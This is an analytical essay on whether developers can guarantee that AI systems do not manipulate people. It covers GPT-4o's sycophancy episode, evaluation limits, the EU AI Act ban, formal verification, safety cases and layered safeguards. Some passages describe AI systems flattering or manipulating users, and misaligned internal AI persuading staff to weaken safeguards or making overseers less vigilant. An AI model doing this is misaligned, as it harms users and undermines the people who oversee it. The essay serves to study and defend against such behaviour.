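After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

These changes address the failure that had just happened. A sycophancy test would probably catch another model that flatters people, but not necessarily one that makes them afraid to seek advice elsewhere. Blocking a release because testers feel uneasy is a broader safeguard, since it doesn't require anyone to have listed the problem beforehand.

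Akbulut and colleagues report that several developers now mention manipulation or related behaviour in the documents they publish about their models, but that standards for testing it are still at an early stage. The manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model and its tests, come from Google DeepMind's experiments with people.

Many other tests examine only a model's text or use a second model to play the user. These tests are cheaper, and because they put nobody at risk, researchers can give the model more hostile instructions. But they can't show whether a real person would change their mind, and simulated users may change how the model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the share of replies containing a tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to use tactics, and from 8.8% to 22.3%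 when it wasn't.

Researchers can't ethically set out to cause serious harm in experiments with people. A participant who loses part of a £1 bonus provides only indirect evidence about someone who might lose their savings. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Monitoring a system in use avoids some of these problems, but usually only the company that runs the system can do it. Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers need the company's permission to study a recommender in operation. Companies rarely give it, because the results could damage their reputation.

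### The European Union's ban

European law gives companies a reason to look at effects as well as intentions. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- a company or other organisation puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
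- the system deploys one of these techniques
- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone, so a sound proof that a system has no incentive to manipulate would not be a complete defence. The ban doesn't apply if the effect is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it, and incentive analysis might reasonably count as one of those steps.

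The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but the ban remains in force. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. It also advises interpreting the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

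The first draft of the EU AI Act named subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people as mechanisms of manipulation. Critics said early on that this list was incomplete. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues used cognitive psychology and behavioural science to argue for a wider account. Legislators later added "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques, which cover far more but are much vaguer.

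*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) called for precise definitions of these terms and for "behaviour" to include preferences, since the two influence each other. The final article still refers only to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines extend the ban on subliminal techniques to those that influence how people form values and opinions.

A broad term such as "manipulative", like the single node $H$, can cover influence that nobody has listed, but regulators and courts then have to decide case by case where it applies. The requirement of significant harm also narrows the ban. A recommender that gradually changed someone's political views could escape it if nobody could show that significant harm was likely.

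### Slow harms, rare harms and a moving baseline

Gradual changes are also hard to measure. The DeepMind and DISARM experiments each ended after one conversation, and OpenAI's trial tracked whether people liked the responses at the time. In its first post about the failed update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

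Developers replace many versions of a model before a study of their slow effects could finish. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A six-month study of one version would have ended well after OpenAI replaced it.

Detecting rare harms requires very large studies, especially if the harms also happen to people who don't use the system. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 10,000 people would have a mental health crisis each month without a chatbot, and that using one raises this to 11. A trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. Among the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same increase would mean 50,000 more crises a month. A company with that many users could run such a trial, but it would also have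 to find out who had a crisis, and people in crisis may stop using the chatbot.

Developers also need a baseline that stays fixed. They can't simply compare users with their earlier selves. Carroll and colleagues note that people change without being manipulated and that many of these changes are good. Someone who reads the news, for example, should end up with different beliefs.

Comparing each new version with the previous one separates the update's effect from other changes in people's lives, but it misses any harm that both versions cause. It can also miss harm that builds up over several updates. Suppose each update makes another 0.5% of users dependent on a chatbot, and the developer investigates only increases of at least 1 percentage point. After ten updates, another 5% of users are dependent, and the developer has not investigated any of the increases.

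The developer could detect this drift by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the original version. But those users would still read what other people had written with the newer versions, and talk to friends who relied on those versions for advice. If the newer versions changed opinions throughout society, they would change the comparison group's opinions too, so the measured difference would be smaller than the real effect.

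## Do these measures together amount to a guarantee?

A developer can combine incentive analysis, limits on output, a short horizon and monitoring. Each misses some manipulation, but several together may catch what any one would miss. Whether they amount to a guarantee depends on what the developer means by "guarantee" and on whether the measures miss the same manipulation.

### Guarantees relative to a model

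*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of safety-critical AI to supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that others can check. The guarantee is derived from the world model, so it protects people only as far as that model is accurate.

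Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone can give the same confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. It is harder to build a theory of people than of bridges, partly because people adapt. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

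They also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% per message, the chance of no errors is about 90% over 100 messages and 37% over 1,000. For manipulation, $\varepsilon$ is hard to estimate. An average error rate from ordinary conversations doesn't apply, because a system that gains from the model's errors will choose messages that produce them.

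Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of ways a person might respond without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every response in the set.

Suppose an AI system advises the operator of a power grid, who can press any of four buttons. If the grid stays within its limits whichever button the operator presses, it is safe even if the advice is a lie, and showing this requires no theory of why operators believe what they read. But a model that allows every response can't show that the advice won't deceive the operator, because any message might. To rule deception out, the developers would have to exclude some responses, and each exclusion is a claim about the operator's mind, like a missing arrow in a causal influence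 diagram.

Incentive analysis has a place in this framework, since one specification that Dalrymple and colleagues mention is that the system has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. They call such a condition conservative because it aims to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. It isn't quite sufficient for manipulation, since a language model can manipulate people because of habits it learned from its training text.

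### Can anyone model people conservatively?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which ruled out certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only to about 40%.

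Dickson thinks that the most serious AI threats all eventually involve people, so a strong guarantee would need precise models of human bodies and minds. For a chatbot, it isn't clear whose minds to model, because a user might post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The specification is as hard to write as the model, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

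*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the framework, argues that the world model can be imprecise as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The paper suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could let the virus in, the virus is safe. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as the path criterion flags harmless systems.

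A sound overapproximation of a person would be complete for that person, because it would allow for everything a message could do to them. The single node $H$ already achieves this, but it flags every system that depends on human responses. The virus test does better because biologists can list the proteins on a cell's surface, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a sentence can affect its reader. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

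Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and is also a good reason to draw a causal influence diagram, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

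Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for systems that plan, but it doesn't cover manipulation that a system finds by trial and error, as the matchmaking system did when it sold maces without regard to what the player thought of them.

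### From chatbots to firewalls

In the defence, the author concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do than to domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The author also doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

The approach is nevertheless meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. It would protect people by containing such a system and letting out only answers that pass the verifier. The critic who asked about psychology also asks how much economically valuable work AI could still do if developers limited it to tasks they can verify this way.

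Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use, and so does the defence. If events depart from the world model, a simpler and more trustworthy backup system takes over. Monitoring would be useful even with a real guarantee, because a guarantee relative to a model leaves open whether the model is right, and monitoring can test this. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but goes too far in objecting that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The backup is less help against manipulation. It may be able to bring a power grid back within its limits, but it can't take back a message that someone has already read.

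Research funding has since moved further from problems that involve people. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this kind of work because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme would instead build better tools for mathematical assurance, and his leading idea for demonstrating them was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* confirms the new focus on tools and cybersecurity.

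In 2024, Dickson accepted that better AI would probably help with proofs, but expected modelling and specification to remain the harder part. A firewall largely avoids that part because its specification covers which data may pass, not how those data affect whoever reads them.

### Carey's assessment

Carey ends his Oxford thesis by assessing how much causal models of incentives have helped AI safety. He concludes that they have made safety problems clearer. For example, they show that tampering with a user's preferences and tampering with training data are the same kind of problem, and that several separate proposals for preventing them work in the same way.

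Carey calls the use of incentive concepts in designing safer systems a "partial success at this stage", because few researchers have turned the theory into practical tests or designs. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, designers need to know either how the system models the manipulation or how users' preferences would develop naturally. But most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. Carey advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses.

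Carey's work on shutting down AI systems follows this advice and produces a guarantee. A system won't harm its human overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. But a system that can manipulate the overseer may be able to make them less vigilant. Carey says researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, including how to give the system an incentive to tell overseers what they need to know. The guarantee therefore assumes much of what a developer would want to prove about manipulation.

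### How engineers argue that a system is safe enough

Nuclear plants and aircraft operate without a proof that nothing can go wrong. Their operators or makers often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how the method works and criticises the way AI researchers have adopted it.

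Engineers begin by identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. They eliminate those they can, then make the others less likely or less severe. They record each hazard and what they did about it in a hazard log. Somebody must then take responsibility for the remaining risk, called the residual risk. British regulation requires this risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the work can stop once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

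Nobody can prove that a hazard log is complete, because checking it would take a second list of everything that could go wrong. Safety engineers work without such a proof by revising the safety case as they learn more, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. This works well when failures are visible, as crashes are. But covert manipulation may never produce an incident that anyone recognises, so a hazard missing from the log might never be added.

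Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI focus too much on tests of the finished system. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Incentive analysis could supply some evidence from earlier in development, since a developer can draw the diagram and change the objective before training begins.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that some AI safety cases count only catastrophes, which one influential definition sets at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Such a case can omit the psychological harm that sycophancy might do. In their example, a developer worries that a model knows too much about weapons and trains it on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Whoever is responsible for the risk may accept more sycophancy as a result. A measure against one hazard can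 therefore give a system an incentive to manipulate, and a safety case should record this even if the developer decides the trade-off is worthwhile.

### A safety case for manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) offers a template that deals with manipulation directly. It addresses AI systems that a company uses internally and that might persuade employees to weaken the safeguards around them. The company can argue that its system is unable to manipulate staff successfully, that its controls would stop an attempt in time, or that the system is trustworthy enough not to try.

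In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought that companies could rely on the AI systems of the time being unable to manipulate people. That has become harder to defend since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is more persuasive than elite debaters, although persuading someone to support a policy is different from persuading an engineer to hand over a model.

Monitoring and limits on output would support an argument from control. Incentive analysis is only partly relevant to trustworthiness, because the template is about systems that have acquired goals their developers didn't intend, and a diagram of the training objective doesn't include those goals. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods of showing trustworthiness largely insufficient.

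The makers of the language tutor would have to adapt the template. Most of the danger to the company comes from what a manipulated employee might do next, whereas the danger with the tutor is harm to the pupil, which counts even if the pupil does nothing unusual afterwards.

### Three measures and a shared blind spot

A safety case usually combines several kinds of protection. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this too, and explain that the failure rates of two components multiply if the failures are independent. Three measures that each miss 10% of manipulative messages would then together miss

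$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of manipulative messages work in a way that none of the three measures can detect. Each measure still misses 10% in total, so it misses about 5.3% of the messages outside the blind spot. Together they miss

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times as many as before. This is what happens when the developer adds a fourth measure that also misses 10%:

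| Measures | Manipulative messages they miss |
|---|---|
| Three, all independent | 0.1% |
| Three with the shared blind spot | 5.01% |
| The same three, and a fourth with the same blind spot | 5.00% |
| The same three, and a fourth that is independent of them | 0.50% |

The fourth measure is almost worthless if it has the same blind spot, and cuts the misses by nine-tenths if it doesn't.

Tests may not reveal the problem. If testers use only tactics they know about, their examples will contain nothing from the blind spot. Each measure will seem to miss 5.3%, and the three together only about 0.015%. The developer would then underestimate the real miss rate by a factor of more than 300.

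### Which measures share assumptions about people?

The percentages are only an illustration, because nobody can count the messages in a blind spot without first recognising them. A developer can still ask which measures depend on the same beliefs about people:

| Pair | Shared assumption about people | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed diagram and reviewers with a list of tactics | The list covers what matters | Making pupils anxious, if nobody thought of anxiety |
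| Detailed diagram and measurement of effects | Partly the same, if one team chooses the features and the outcomes | Loss of trust in parents |
| MONA's approval and reviewers | Judges recognise manipulation when they see it | A friendly remark that begins to make a user dependent |
| One-step scoring and a cap on the number of possible outputs | None | A one-word reply that flatters at once |
| Single-node diagram and a cap on the number of possible outputs | None | A harmful short answer that the system gives by accident |

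Measures can also fail together for reasons unrelated to psychology. Incentive analysis and one-step scoring both deal with what training rewards, so neither addresses manipulation that a language model copied from novels. Both also miss the incentive created when a company keeps whichever version of a system earns the most, unless someone includes that choice in the analysis.

Measuring effects is probably the best addition to a detailed diagram, provided the outcomes measured are broad, such as hospital visits. The choice of outcomes matters less if the people making it did not also draw the diagram and write the list of tactics, because a team that does all three can overlook the same thing each time.

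This is a practical reason to follow Carroll and colleagues' recommendation of auditing and more democratic control of AI systems alongside technical work. Auditors who start without the developer's list may think of something that isn't on it. Users and the public can also say which changes in themselves they would object to, which can't be determined from a diagram. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want society to help decide what counts as acceptable risk, and they see explicit specifications as a way for outsiders to challenge a developer's assumptions. But auditors and the public share most of their culture's beliefs about psychology with the developers, so involving them would reduce the shared blind spot without eliminating it.

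### Where incentive analysis could stand alone

None of these writers proposes incentive analysis as a complete safeguard for a system that talks to people. The case for using it alone is much stronger in narrow settings, most clearly in theorem proving. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a proof checker and adds proved facts to a library. It trains on mathematics and computer science and learns little about the outside world.

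With a tamper-proof checker, the single node $H$ is enough to rule out an incentive to influence anyone, and the developers can confirm the missing arrow by reading the code. No discovery in psychology could overturn the result. Monitoring would add little, since the agent never gains from the kind of influence being monitored.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes how to close a remaining gap, in which a system hides a message in its choice between several correct solutions. If the verifier also proves that the solution is the only correct one, the system can only give it or decline to answer. It then controls a single bit, so by the counting bound it can choose between at most two effects on the reader.

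Even here, incentive analysis relies partly on the setting's limits on what the agent can say and what it knows. The result would also no longer hold if the company began choosing between provers by how much customers liked them. But engineers and managers can check these conditions, and while they are met, a developer could reasonably rely on the analysis without a further model of the reader.

### What it adds to a combination

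For a chatbot or a recommender, incentive analysis can make the other measures work better. The layering arithmetic assumes that a system's messages fall into the gaps between measures only by chance. A system that gains from manipulation will be drawn towards those gaps, as the sales system was drawn to the frightening messages its developers hadn't blocked.

If the developers have removed the incentive, the system has no such reason to favour messages that get past the measures. Suppose a language model manipulates in one message out of 1,000, only because people in its training text did. If three independent measures each miss 10% of manipulative messages, about one message in a million would be manipulative and get past all three.

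The benefit is smaller if the system still has an incentive to do something that manipulates people as a side effect, as when a repaired recommender keeps showing the posts that stir up its users. The benefit disappears if the diagram omits the route the system uses, such as the tutor's route through anxiety.

A diagram can also help developers decide what to monitor. An arrow directly from lessons to test results represents every effect the designers haven't named, so it is a reason to measure pupils' wellbeing broadly. A path the developers can't remove, such as one through users' approval, deserves its own test because, as Carey notes, the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.
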